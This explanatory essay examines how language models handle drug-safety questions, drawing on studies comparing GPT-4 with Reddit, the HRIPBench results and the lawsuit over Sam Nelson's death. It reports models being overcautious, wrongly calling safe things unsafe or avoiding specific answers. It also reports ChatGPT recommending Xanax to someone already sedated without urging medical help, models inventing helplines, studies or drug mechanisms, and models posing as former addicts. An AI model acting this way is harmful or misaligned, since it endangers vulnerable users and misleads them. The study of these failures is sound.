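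Tracing tools could then help explain a difference. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace searches the training data of its open models for word-for-word matches with an answer, so it could show that a phrase also appears in a forum thread. A match would not prove that the thread caused the answer, and the lack of one would not rule it out. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of the passages word for word without having read them in that form. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer. The older ones require retraining tens to thousands of models, but some recent ones work without retraining.

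If a small model showed no difference, that would be weak evidence about a commercial assistant. OLMo-2-1B correctly answered only 25% of questions about facts that Bordt and Pawelczyk had deliberately taught it, so it might fail to learn a forum's advice because it learns few rare facts. Larger models also showed a stronger preference for reliable sources in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and for newspaper style in experiments by Li and colleagues. A larger model might therefore remember more of what forums contain but also discount more of it. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, then give each pair of models the same post-training and test them again.

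## Reddit answers and GPT-4 answers on opioid addiction

Until someone trains matching models with and without drug forum data, the closest substitute is to ask a finished model questions that forum members have already answered. In *Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder*, Mittal, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and counted how often it and Reddit users repeated five myths about opioid addiction. GPT-4 repeated every myth less often than Reddit users did, even though it was told to write like one.

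### Seventy thousand questions

The questions came from 19 subreddits about opioids, including r/Methadone, r/OpiatesRecovery and r/Heroin. Mittal and colleagues started with 150,436 posts from January 2018 to September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written nearly all the replies. They dropped posts that had no replies or a below-average vote score, which left 70,149, and took the top-voted reply to each. Readers are more likely to see these replies than any others, but the sample doesn't represent everything on the forums, because it leaves out myths that members voted down and corrections posted under the top reply.

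GPT-4 then answered the same questions. When the prompt contained only the question, it wrote a bulleted list, unlike a typical Reddit reply. The final prompt therefore told GPT-4 that it was a Reddit user who gathers health information and often answers posts about opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). This made its answers similar in form to the Reddit ones. But most people who consult ChatGPT don't assign it a role, and the study did not count myths in the answers GPT-4 gives without one.

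For *Identification of Myths and Misinformation About Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* (ElSherief, Sumner and colleagues, 2024), two clinicians and an epidemiologist had already labelled social media posts that promoted or countered the myths. Several of the myths discourage people from taking methadone or buprenorphine (an ingredient of Suboxone), which lower the risk of a fatal overdose. Only about 11% of Americans with opioid use disorder received medication for it in 2020.

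The table gives the share of the 70,149 replies that promoted or countered each myth. A ratio above 1 means more replies promoted the myth than countered it.

| Myth | Reddit: promote | Reddit: counter | Reddit: ratio | GPT-4: promote | GPT-4: counter | GPT-4: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment with medication just replaces one drug with another | 1.44% | 1.58% | 0.912 | 0.26% | 3.17% | 0.082 |
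| Addiction is a moral failing, not a treatable disease | 1.24% | 3.02% | 0.411 | 0.11% | 16.54% | 0.007 |
| The goal of treatment is to stop taking all opioids | 0.22% | 2.84% | 0.077 | 0.09% | 4.77% | 0.019 |
| Only certain kinds of people are vulnerable to addiction | 2.27% | 1.27% | 1.787 | 0.24% | 2.28% | 0.105 |
| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 1.32% | 2.73% | 0.482 | 0.10% | 8.39% | 0.012 |

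The last myth equates withdrawal with loss of control. Someone who takes methadone as prescribed will have withdrawal symptoms if they stop, but may have full control over their use. The myth about stopping all opioids is partly a view about the goal of treatment, so a reply that promotes it isn't wrong in the same way as one that makes a false claim about a drug.

### Where GPT-4 departed from the forum

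Even on Reddit, few replies promoted any of the five myths, and four of the myths drew more replies countering them than promoting them. A model that copied these replies would therefore have argued against those four myths more often than for them.

The myth that only certain people are vulnerable to addiction is the better test, because more of Reddit's top-voted replies promoted it (1,592) than countered it (891). In one, the user warned that going to a clinic would lead to relapse "if you're weak like me". GPT-4 promoted the myth in 168 replies and countered it in 1,599. Among replies that took a side, 64% of Reddit's promoted the myth, compared with under 10% of GPT-4's.

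GPT-4 still repeated the myths occasionally. One reply read "Live substance-free. Get off Suboxone", which tells someone to give up a medicine that could prevent a fatal overdose.

These myths are also common outside drug forums. *Characterizing and Identifying the Prevalence of Web-Based Misinformation Relating to Medication* (2021) looked for the claim that medication just replaces one drug with another. It appeared in 0.4% of posts on Reddit and Drugs-Forum, 0.58% of YouTube comments and 0.9% of tweets. The Reddit figure is lower than the 1.44% in the table, probably in part because the earlier study covered all posts and comments in its chosen subreddits, not just top-voted answers to questions. In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 20% of YouTube search results about opioids and their treatment supported at least one of eight myths, including these five.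 Removing every drug forum from a corpus could still leave plenty of text that repeats the myths.

### Counting something this rare

Nobody could read 140,298 replies for five myths, so Mittal and colleagues used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, as a classifier. For each myth, it saw five labelled examples and then judged each reply. When very few replies promote a myth, even a small rate of false alarms can distort the count:

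share flagged = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Recall is the proportion of myth-promoting replies that the classifier catches. Suppose 0.2% of GPT-4's replies promoted a myth, and the classifier caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 0.26% of all replies, which matches the highest GPT-4 figure in the table, and nearly four in ten of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

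To check the classifier, Mittal and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen replies for each myth, half from Reddit and half from GPT-4. They reported that 80% to 86% of its positive judgements were correct and its recall was 76% to 83%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the final counts. At the rates in the table, 100 random replies would have about an 86% chance of including none that promoted the myth about stopping all opioids. Without such replies, recall can't be calculated, and they don't explain how their samples included enough of them.

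The samples were also too small to rule out false alarms as the cause of the gap. Even if the classifier had made no false alarms in 50 Reddit replies, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). For the myth about replacing one drug with another, the difference between Reddit and GPT-4 is only 1.2 percentage points.

The errors the researchers describe would have made the gap look smaller, though. The classifier missed a Reddit reply that recommended "CT" (cold turkey, or stopping suddenly), and it wrongly flagged a GPT-4 reply that used the word "dependence" correctly. Another label is debatable. A Reddit user wrote that the body becomes dependent on methadone and that people stay on it forever, "and that's okay!" The classifier labeled this as countering the first myth. The researchers, who were not clinicians, thought it promoted the myth, but a doctor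 might well agree with the classifier's label.

GPT-4 probably repeated the myths less often, since the gap appears for all five and reaches thirteenfold for one. But the exact ratios for GPT-4 are much less certain, because they depend on 63 to 182 flagged replies per myth. A stronger check would have clinicians read several hundred flagged replies from each group, along with a sample of the unflagged ones. Jung and colleagues did a partial version of this for YouTube. They used a model to pick out videos likely to support or oppose a myth, because a random sample would have been mostly irrelevant, and six clinical researchers then labelled 310 of them.

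### Confident myths

Replies that promoted myths also tended to sound more confident. One Reddit user told someone considering methadone, "You'll be addicted. Trust me, stay away pal!" Mittal and colleagues used software that scores text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as trust (language that invites the reader to rely on the writer) and power (language of authority and control). Text that promoted a myth scored higher on trust for all five myths and on power for nearly all of them, both on Reddit and in GPT-4's replies. Replies that countered a myth scored higher on knowledge.

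Most of these differences are slight. For the first myth, the average trust score on Reddit was 0.031 for promoting replies and 0.028 for countering ones. The researchers checked each measure on only 20 replies, the ten with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and that doesn't show that the measure can reliably detect such a small difference. The pattern also isn't good evidence that GPT-4 learned its confidence from forums, because "It's just another addiction" is a blunter claim than an explanation of how methadone works, whoever writes it.

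GPT-4 sounded much less like the forum on conflict, which measures disagreement and opposing views. Reddit replies that promoted the first myth averaged 0.467, and GPT-4's averaged 0.086. But GPT-4 did argue from experience, as forum users do. It wrote "take it from me" in one reply, and in another, to someone recovering from heroin addiction, it used the words "like me", as if it had been addicted too. Post-training had not removed this voice, and a prompt could bring it back, although GPT-4 could have learned it from any first-person writing online.

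A model can also pick up forum language from the person asking. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) describes tests in which models often used labels such as "addict", particularly when the user had used them first. A study of an assistant's tone would need to vary the wording of the questions to separate this effect from the effect of training.

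Readers may judge a reply by its tone. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (Mittal, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,141 American adults read eight top-voted Reddit replies, eight replies by the same version of GPT-4, or nothing. On a five-point scale, support for treatment with medication rose by 0.25 points among those who read GPT-4's replies, 0.01 among those who read Reddit's and 0.11 among those who read nothing. Participants also found GPT-4's replies more credible. That is good when a reply is accurate, but the rare myth from GPT-4 might persuade more people than the same myth on Reddit. The experiment didn't test this, and the participants came from the general public, not from opioid forums.

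### Why GPT-4 might have done better

Mittal and colleagues compared forum replies with those of a fully trained model, so they can't say which stage of training made the difference. GPT-4 may have learned the accurate view in pretraining, since American health agencies and medical schools publish pages that debunk these myths. Or it may have learned the myths too, and post-training may have made it less likely to express them. The 16.54% figure for countering the idea that addiction is a moral failing is consistent with both explanations. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "Addiction is a disease, not a moral failing", which a health agency might publish and which people rating an assistant's answers would probably reward.

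The prompt could also have helped, because it described someone who gathers health information, a more careful character than many people who reply on r/Heroin. Researchers could test these explanations by asking an open model the same questions before and after post-training, with and without the Reddit role. If the pretrained version repeated the myths about as often as Reddit users and the post-trained version did not, post-training would be the likely reason.

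GPT-4 may also have read some of these threads during pretraining, including the top-voted replies, but it usually wrote something better. A model doesn't seem to need to have read a thread to do this. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 20 posts from a self-improvement subreddit, all written after the model's training data ended. Three of the researchers rated its advice above the top Reddit comments for effectiveness, clarity and support, but also found it more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the person asking.

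### What a count of myths leaves out

The five myths are about addiction and its treatment, not about which drugs are dangerous together. They probably made the test easier for GPT-4, because they are well known and experts have published corrections, which may not exist for an unusual drug combination. GPT-4's low rates are therefore weak evidence about whether it would repeat the survivors' view of a drug like loperamide.

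A reply can also contain no myths and still be unsafe. One person on r/opiates had fallen asleep at work, been sent home, and wanted to blame food poisoning. The top reply suggested claiming insomnia instead and joked that "addicts" quickly learn to lie. GPT-4 suggested blaming potato salad or chicken. Its answer was kinder, but the excerpt quoted in the study doesn't mention that unusual sleepiness can be a warning sign of an overdose.

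### Newer models

The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies tested different things. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance*, reports on a test in which addiction specialists and students rated answers from the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT to 14 common questions. They found none of the answers incorrect or dangerously misleading, but the answer about withdrawal did not warn that stopping alcohol or benzodiazepines can be fatal. The Polish psychiatrists found similar omissions on Hyperreal. The test questions were tidier than most forum posts, since the researchers began by asking ChatGPT to suggest them.

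Results for one company's model may not hold for another's. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored four models' advice on safer injecting and local services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 18%. All four developers could have trained on forum text, so its presence alone would not explain the differences.

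*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra et al., 2026) comes closest to showing how newer models handle a false belief. It uses 100 questions from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where verified clinicians answer, in which the person asking had assumed something false or unsafe. GPT-5 challenged at least one such assumption in 88% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 78%. But GPT-5 also went along with the false assumption in 73% of its answers, and Claude in 60%, often by correcting the person and then giving the advice they had asked for anyway. Doctors examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

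Someone who asked how to get off methadone quickly might get an answer with one sentence in favour of staying on it, followed by a detailed plan for stopping. A count like the one by Mittal and colleagues could include that answer among those that counter a myth.

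## HRIPBench, a test of models against harm reduction sources

HRIPBench, the 2025 test by Wang and colleagues, directly tests whether a model knows which drugs are dangerous to combine, which Mittal and colleagues did not test. Wang's team asked 11 models 2,160 drug safety questions, once without help and once with passages from harm reduction sources. The models were usually more cautious than the sources, but occasionally made a potentially fatal combination sound safe.

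### Where the questions came from

Wang and colleagues took the correct answers from four sources. These are Talk to Frank, the British government's drug information service; DrugScience, an independent scientific body chaired by Professor David Nutt; Drugs and Me, which health professionals and researchers run; and TripSit. The researchers also considered Bluelight and Erowid, but left out Bluelight because its threads were too irregular for software to extract data from, and Erowid because it held a lot of old content.

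GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 2,010 of the questions from passages in these sources, along with an answer to each and the exact sentences that supported it. Of these, 1,638 are yes-or-no questions about a safety limit, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. The other 372 have a quantity as the answer. A script produced the remaining 150 by putting pairs of drugs from TripSit's chart into the question "Is it safe to mix A and B?"

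The questions average 11 words, which leaves little room for the person's age, health or prescriptions. Real questions often include such details, and a good adviser would ask about them if they were missing. Models got no credit for asking, because each answer had to begin with "yes" or "no", a number or a risk label, followed by a brief explanation.

Four of the models came from OpenAI, five were general-purpose open models and two were medical models. In the second round, software searched the four sources and gave the model the three best passages for each question. The correct answers came from the same sources, so retrieval would probably help less outside the test, where people may ask about drugs that none of the sources cover.

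### How TripSit rates a combination

People from r/drugs, a subreddit about recreational drugs, helped make the TripSit chart that supplied the correct answers to all 150 combination questions. TripSit introduced the first version as several months' work by "the TripSit and r/drugs team". In version 3.0, TripSit made many corrections and explained more fully why certain combinations are dangerous. When it announced that version, it told readers not to use the chart as their only reference.

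TripSit uses "Dangerous" for combinations that people should always avoid because they could be fatal, and "Unsafe" for those with a considerable risk of physical harm. "Caution" means that a combination isn't usually physically harmful but may be unpleasant or unpredictable. Three "Low Risk" labels distinguish drugs whose effects strengthen each other, add together or weaken each other, and a further label is "Unknown". The labels don't give probabilities, so two "Dangerous" combinations could have very different death rates.

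Anyone who cites a reliable source can propose a change to TripSit's chart through GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and TripSit's team reviews the proposal. TripSit is also collecting trip reports on the combinations in the chart, but its project page doesn't explain how much weight they will have. If they influence the ratings, the chart could have the same reporting bias as forum posts.

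According to the same page, the chart had gone "a while" without a substantial update, and there was no good way to modify the database. Wang and colleagues required their sources to show evidence of recent updates, so the chart was a questionable choice by their own standard. The chart still lacked lithium in early 2025, so the benchmark probably doesn't test the combination of lithium and LSD.

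The chart is still a reasonable reference despite these weaknesses. For example, its warning about combining opioids with benzodiazepines agrees with medical evidence that the two together can stop a person's breathing. Its ratings are more doubtful where there is little clinical evidence and most of the available information comes from users' accounts.

TripSit's influence may also extend beyond the combination questions. One yes-or-no question is whether it is safe to combine LSD with 2C-B, another psychedelic. The answer is "yes", and the supporting passage, credited to Drugs and Me, closely matches TripSit's definition of a low-risk combination. The passage includes the condition "when used carefully", which someone who reads only the "yes" would miss. Acting on that answer could be disastrous for someone taking lithium.

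### Mostly wrong by saying "no"

Without retrieval, the best model on the yes-or-no questions was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which got 88.8% right. Retrieval improved the scores of nine of the 11 models. It raised o3-mini, a slightly older OpenAI model, from 87.7% to 95.0%, and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 88.0% to 95.3%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models were too cautious or too relaxed. For that, Wang and colleagues report two other measures:

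precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers the model gave

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions for which "yes" was correct

GPT-4.1 had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 78.0% without retrieval. When it answered "yes", it was nearly always right, but it answered "no" to 22% of the questions for which "yes" was correct. The published scores imply that "yes" was correct for about 48% of the questions, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors of each kind the models made:

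| Model | Accuracy alone | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Accuracy with retrieval | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.0% | 174 | 23 | 93.0% | 92 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 87.7% | 165 | 37 | 95.0% | 50 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 88.0% | 177 | 20 | 95.3% | 54 | 22 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 86.3% | 216 | 8 | 93.3% | 95 | 15 |
| OpenBio-70B | 59.0% | 668 | 2 | 55.1% | 734 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten of GPT-4.1's errors were wrong "no" answers. Wang and colleagues interpret "no" as "not safe", so in most of these errors the model would have called something unsafe when the sources did not. OpenBio-70B, one of the medical models, answered "no" to most questions and scored little better than the 52% it would have got by answering "no" every time.

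However, "no" is sometimes the riskier answer. Of the 1,638 questions, 444 are about contraindications, meaning circumstances in which someone should not take a drug, and 221 are about requirements. If someone asks whether people with heart disease should avoid a stimulant, "no" is the dangerous reply. The published scores don't separate these questions from the rest, so they can't prove that the models were too cautious. Better evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who read some of the wrong answers and found that many came from greater sensitivity to risk. In others, the model reversed the correct answer by adding a condition such as "under medical supervision".

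Retrieval corrected many of the wrong "no" answers but hardly any of the wrong "yes" answers. GPT-4.1 gave about 23 wrong "yes" answers with or without it, and LLaMA-3.3-70B's rose from about 8 to 15. When the question is whether something is safe, a wrong "yes" is the error that could kill someone. A service could therefore report a large gain in accuracy from retrieval without giving fewer of these dangerous answers.

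Some models also answered fewer questions with retrieval. Qwen-3-32B's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.4%, but the share of yes-or-no questions it answered validly fell from 96.3% to 49.4%. The accuracy scores evidently exclude invalid answers. As a share of all these questions, Qwen's correct answers fell from about 79% to 43%.

The low score of OpenBio-70B is also a clue to the source of overcaution. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 3, an earlier model in the same family as LLaMA-3.3-70B. The two models probably learned from similar pretraining data, yet their accuracy differed by 27 percentage points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the base versions differ, but it suggests that training after pretraining can strongly affect how a model answers questions about drugs.

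### Errors in quantities

The models did much worse on quantities. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell within a margin of the source's figure, and tried margins of 0%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If a source said that a drug takes 20 minutes to work, any answer from 10 to 30 minutes would count as correct at the 50% margin. Even at that margin, accuracy was often below 60%.

Only 123 of the 372 questions are about doses. Another 176 are about timing, such as how quickly a drug takes effect, and 73 are about purity. An error in the length of withdrawal is usually less serious than an error in a dose, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the overall score counts both errors equally.

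The scoring also treats answers that are too high and too low as equally wrong. Overstating a dose is usually more dangerous than understating it, but understating the time a drug takes to work may be worse than overstating it, because someone who feels nothing by the stated time may take more.

In one example about ketamine, o3-mini gave a figure a third higher than the source's. Wang and colleagues call this a significant safety risk, and it could well be, since people react very differently to the drug. But the source had given a minimum, so the model's higher figure didn't strictly contradict it. Software that compares two numbers would miss this distinction, which a person reading the answers would notice.

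Poor recall of numbers is not good evidence of forum influence, because the test can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Forum members give conflicting figures, and models also have trouble learning any fact that appears only a few times in their training data.

### Overstated and understated combinations

For the combination questions, the prompt listed six of TripSit's labels, defined almost as TripSit defines them. It left out "Unknown", so a model with no information about two drugs had to guess. In ordinary use, an assistant could say it didn't know, which would often be the safest answer.

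Most models overstated the risk more often than they understated it. Wang and colleagues present the proportions only in charts, but they describe one severe understatement in detail. TripSit rates opioids with ketamine "Dangerous" because a person who falls unconscious may choke on vomit. But o4-mini described the combination as low risk "under careful medical supervision". People who ask a chatbot this question are unlikely to have a doctor watching them.

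Overstating risk is safer in any single answer, but if a model calls almost every combination dangerous, its warnings don't help anyone pick out the deadly ones. People who have already taken a combination without harm may also stop believing the model's warnings.

Retrieval removed the severe understatements of risk, but models then made more slight ones. Wang and colleagues define an ordinary understatement as one level too low and a severe one as two or more. However, their example of a one-level error is a "Dangerous" combination labelled "Caution", and TripSit has "Unsafe" between the two. They also describe o4-mini's answer on ketamine as two levels too low, when it is three on TripSit's scale. If they counted this way throughout, the milder errors could include telling someone that a potentially fatal combination isn't usually harmful.

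The test could also miss rare severe errors, since it covers only 150 combinations and they are not a random sample of what people take.

More surprisingly, models still understated risks when the chart was among the documents they could draw on. Either the search missed the right entry or the model didn't follow it. These failures need different remedies, and the published results don't show how common each was.

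Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the models' explanations matched the sources. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, o4-mini's explanations of combinations scored 86.0% without retrieval and only 87.1% with it, even though retrieval had removed the most dangerous errors. Measures like this are poor tests of safety because an explanation that sounds right but reaches the wrong conclusion can still score high.

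### Comparing the errors with the forum hypotheses

Most of the models in HRIPBench overstated the risk of drug combinations. If they had simply absorbed survivors' accounts, they would tend to understate it, especially for combinations that kill. Forum text is therefore unlikely to be the main influence on how cautious these models sound, though it may still affect which combinations they rate as worse than others.

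Post-training could hide such an effect by making a model more cautious about everything. For example, a pretrained model might rate one deadly combination two levels too low and the others correctly. If post-training then raised every rating by one level, the finished model would overstate most risks but still understate the deadly one. To detect this, researchers would need to check how a model ranks combinations as well as its average level of caution.

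The error on opioids with ketamine could reflect reporting bias, since someone who chokes to death while unconscious can't write about it. But o4-mini's mention of medical supervision suggests another explanation. Anaesthetists give ketamine and opioids together while monitoring the patient's breathing, and medical articles describe this as routine. A model could learn from accurate hospital text that the combination is manageable and repeat this to someone at home. Removing drug forums from the training data would not prevent that error.

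Another mistake looks more like guesswork. When asked about combining caffeine with DOx, a group of long-lasting psychedelics, o3-mini chose "Low Risk & Decrease" on the grounds that caffeine might counteract the "sedative action" of DOx. TripSit rates the combination "Caution", partly because both drugs are stimulating. With retrieval, o3-mini chose the right label. Few people write about DOx, so the model may have had too little training data on it and generated a plausible but made-up mechanism.

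HRIPBench's answer key comes from harm reduction sources, so the benchmark can measure how well a model agrees with those sources but can't detect a bias they share with the model. If TripSit's volunteers had underrated the risk of a drug combination because nobody posted about the deaths, a model with the same bias would get full marks, and a more cautious model would lose marks. Some of the models may also have been trained on TripSit's chart, since it is public.

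Researchers could still use the questions Wang and colleagues have published to check whether models understate the risk more for combinations that can kill quietly, for example by stopping someone's breathing in their sleep, than for those with frightening but survivable effects.

### Other tests on drug questions

Earlier researchers had found dangerous errors in answers that experts rated highly. Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, took 75 questions from three Reddit communities about recovery from alcohol, cannabis and opioids. They put the questions to ChatGPT-4 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2, using prompts designed to prevent refusals. Seven clinicians, who weren't told that a machine had written the answers, rated their overall quality on a five-point scale. LLaMA-2 averaged 4.18 and ChatGPT-4 averaged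 3.92.

A substance use counsellor who checked the facts found that LLaMA-2 had invented a helpline number and cited studies that don't exist. Both LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT-4 gave dangerous advice, and ChatGPT-4 ignored some mentions of suicidal thoughts. Giorgi and colleagues hadn't asked the clinicians to look for such errors, so the high ratings may largely reflect how warm and thorough the answers seemed. Brenda Curtis, the study's senior author, argues in Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* that people can trust an answer's mistakes because the answer seems credible.

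The wording of a question also affected the answer. Giorgi and colleagues took one person's question about whether it was safe to stop heavy, long-term heroin use abruptly at home, and had GPT-4 rephrase its background 100 times. GPT-4 answered "yes" to 23 of the versions. They had set the model to produce unusually varied text, so the figure probably overstates how often an ordinary user would have received that answer. But it still shows that testing each question once, as HRIPBench does, can miss a dangerous reply.

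Overcaution also appeared in a test about prescribed drugs. In *Lived Experience Not Found*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2024) asked nine models whether Reddit posts described a harmful reaction to psychiatric medication. Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model when given no examples, reported a reaction in 42% of the posts that experts judged to contain none. For Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, the figure was 97%. The experts also found the task hard, and all three initially agreed on only 48% of the posts. Chandra and colleagues call the models "risk-averse". Because the drugs were legal medicines, rules against discussing illegal drugs can't fully explain the pattern.

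Models from different companies also vary in how often they give specific answers. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of drug treatment and interactions, Gemini Advanced 2.0 often avoided specific answers, citing the danger of following a treatment without seeing a doctor. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were more accurate than Gemini.

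No 2026 study appears to have tested that year's leading models on recreational drug combinations. The newest models in HRIPBench date from spring 2025, so its scores may not apply to their successors. *MixRx* (Surana, Saidock and Chacon, 2026) tested whether models could classify how drugs interact, but it used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and a version of Mistral. Its best model averaged 81.5% after fine-tuning. Its labels described whether drugs add to, strengthen or oppose each other, not how dangerous they are together.

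Other recent tests concentrate on medicines. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated consultations built around a database of 28,781 drug interactions and 6,725 contraindications, and *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) covers over-the-counter medicines. The evidence is thin even for medicines, since the studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a March 2026 review, mostly used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

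HRIPBench's lead author has since built a system for people who use drugs. In *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, Wang (2026) reports that forum moderators who reviewed the prototype considered it more helpful than Reddit's existing automated tools. Wang also found risks that he thinks require human oversight and clear limits on what such a system may do.

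## The death of Sam Nelson and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Xanax is a brand of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine that doctors prescribe for anxiety, and kratom is a herbal product with opioid-like effects. On 12 May 2026 his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT coached Nelson to combine the drugs.

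In HRIPBench, models answered short questions with no earlier conversation, and most erred on the side of caution. Nelson, by contrast, had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for more than a year. His case can't show how often such advice goes wrong, because people who get sensible answers have no reason to sue. But the chats suggest that a chatbot can describe a danger correctly and still lead someone into it.

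### What the parents allege and what the chats show

Most of the public detail comes from the parents' 57-page complaint. The fullest account of it is PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), which describes screenshots of chats from April 2023 to the morning Nelson died. The screenshots are better evidence than the lawyers' arguments because they show what ChatGPT wrote, but the lawyers chose which ones to include. Nelson's chats ran to about 1,400 messages a month by the end, so the complaint can reproduce only a small part of them.

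Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems. When his mother asked whether it was always reliable, he said it "had to be right" because it had access to "everything on the Internet", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). But a model trained on everything on the internet would also have learned from the false information there.

On the day he died, Nelson felt sick after taking kratom. ChatGPT acknowledged that he had taken too much, then recommended Xanax for the nausea as one of his "best moves right now". Earlier in the conversation, it had written that mixing sedatives to reach a heavy, drowsy high is "how people stop breathing". Nelson later described blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing. His parents allege that ChatGPT never told him to get medical help. It offered more suggestions for the nausea, one involving Benadryl,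 another drug that causes drowsiness.

Accounts differ on how clearly ChatGPT warned him. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* summarises the parents' claim that ChatGPT told him the combination was safe. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that it told him the combination could be risky, but not that it could be deadly. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, says that it recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". That may be true of the message recommending Xanax, but the complaint also quotes the earlier remark about breathing. The quoted chats best support the narrower claim that ChatGPT described the danger in general terms but failed to apply it to him.

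It is also unclear who first suggested Xanax. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT suggested it unprompted, while Futurism reports that Nelson asked whether Xanax would help. Both accounts could be partly right if Nelson named the drug and ChatGPT volunteered an amount.

Toxicology tests found alcohol as well as Xanax and kratom, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*. The exchanges that reporters quote from that morning don't mention alcohol, so ChatGPT may not have known Nelson had been drinking. But a pharmacist would have asked what else he had taken before suggesting anything.

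### When ChatGPT stopped refusing

The parents allege that ChatGPT refused to discuss recreational drugs until OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Nelson was using when he died. Some reports date the change to April 2024, but GPT-4o did not come out until 13 May. The April date probably comes from a screenshot in which ChatGPT was still refusing. PPC Land gives these dates from the complaint:

| Date | Event |
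|---|---|
| January 2024 | Nelson starts asking how to combine drugs safely, and ChatGPT declines to help |
| 9 April 2024 | A screenshot shows ChatGPT refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 3 June 2024 | ChatGPT's memory records that Nelson has a problem with several drugs |
| 1 December 2024 | A screenshot shows ChatGPT listing pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another |
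| 31 May 2025 | ChatGPT recommends Xanax, and Nelson dies |

Gizmodo reports an even earlier refusal, in the autumn of 2023. All these refusals came before GPT-4o's launch and the quoted advice came after it, which fits the parents' account. But nearly eight months separate the April refusal from the December advice, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in between. The change could have come with the launch, with a later update, or gradually.

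Nelson's questions may have changed too. He often asked "will I be ok if" or "is it safe to consume", and a model may answer a question about safety when it would refuse one about getting high. GPT-4o also still gave warnings. Engadget describes a chat in which ChatGPT told him about the dangers of taking cocaine, alcohol and diphenhydramine (the drug in Benadryl) in quick succession. To test the change properly, researchers would need to put the same questions to both models.

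The parents blame OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to the complaint, OpenAI updated it to tell models to "inform" people without influencing them on topics including drug use, and to avoid sounding "judgmental" or "preachy". Harm reduction workers also try not to judge, because people who expect a lecture may stop asking. But a worker who heard that someone had taken too much of an opioid-like drug and now had blurred vision would call an ambulance, so a rule against preaching doesn't explain why ChatGPT failed to recommend one.

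### OpenAI's reply and the case in court

OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation" and told reporters that the chats took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards are designed to recognise distress, handle harmful requests safely and direct people to real-world help. In the statement, which CBS News quotes at length, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the exchanges in the complaint. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget, so outside researchers can no longer put Nelson's questions to that model in ChatGPT.

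Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) identifies the case as Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation and lists claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. They want damages and a pause to ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI announced in January 2026 that lets people upload their medical records.

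They also want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about illicit drugs and automatically end conversations during medical crises. A refusal might have protected Nelson on the day he died. But refusing every such question would block warnings about deadly combinations, and some people would go back to forums for answers. Ending a conversation in an emergency could be dangerous unless the last message included an instruction to call an ambulance.

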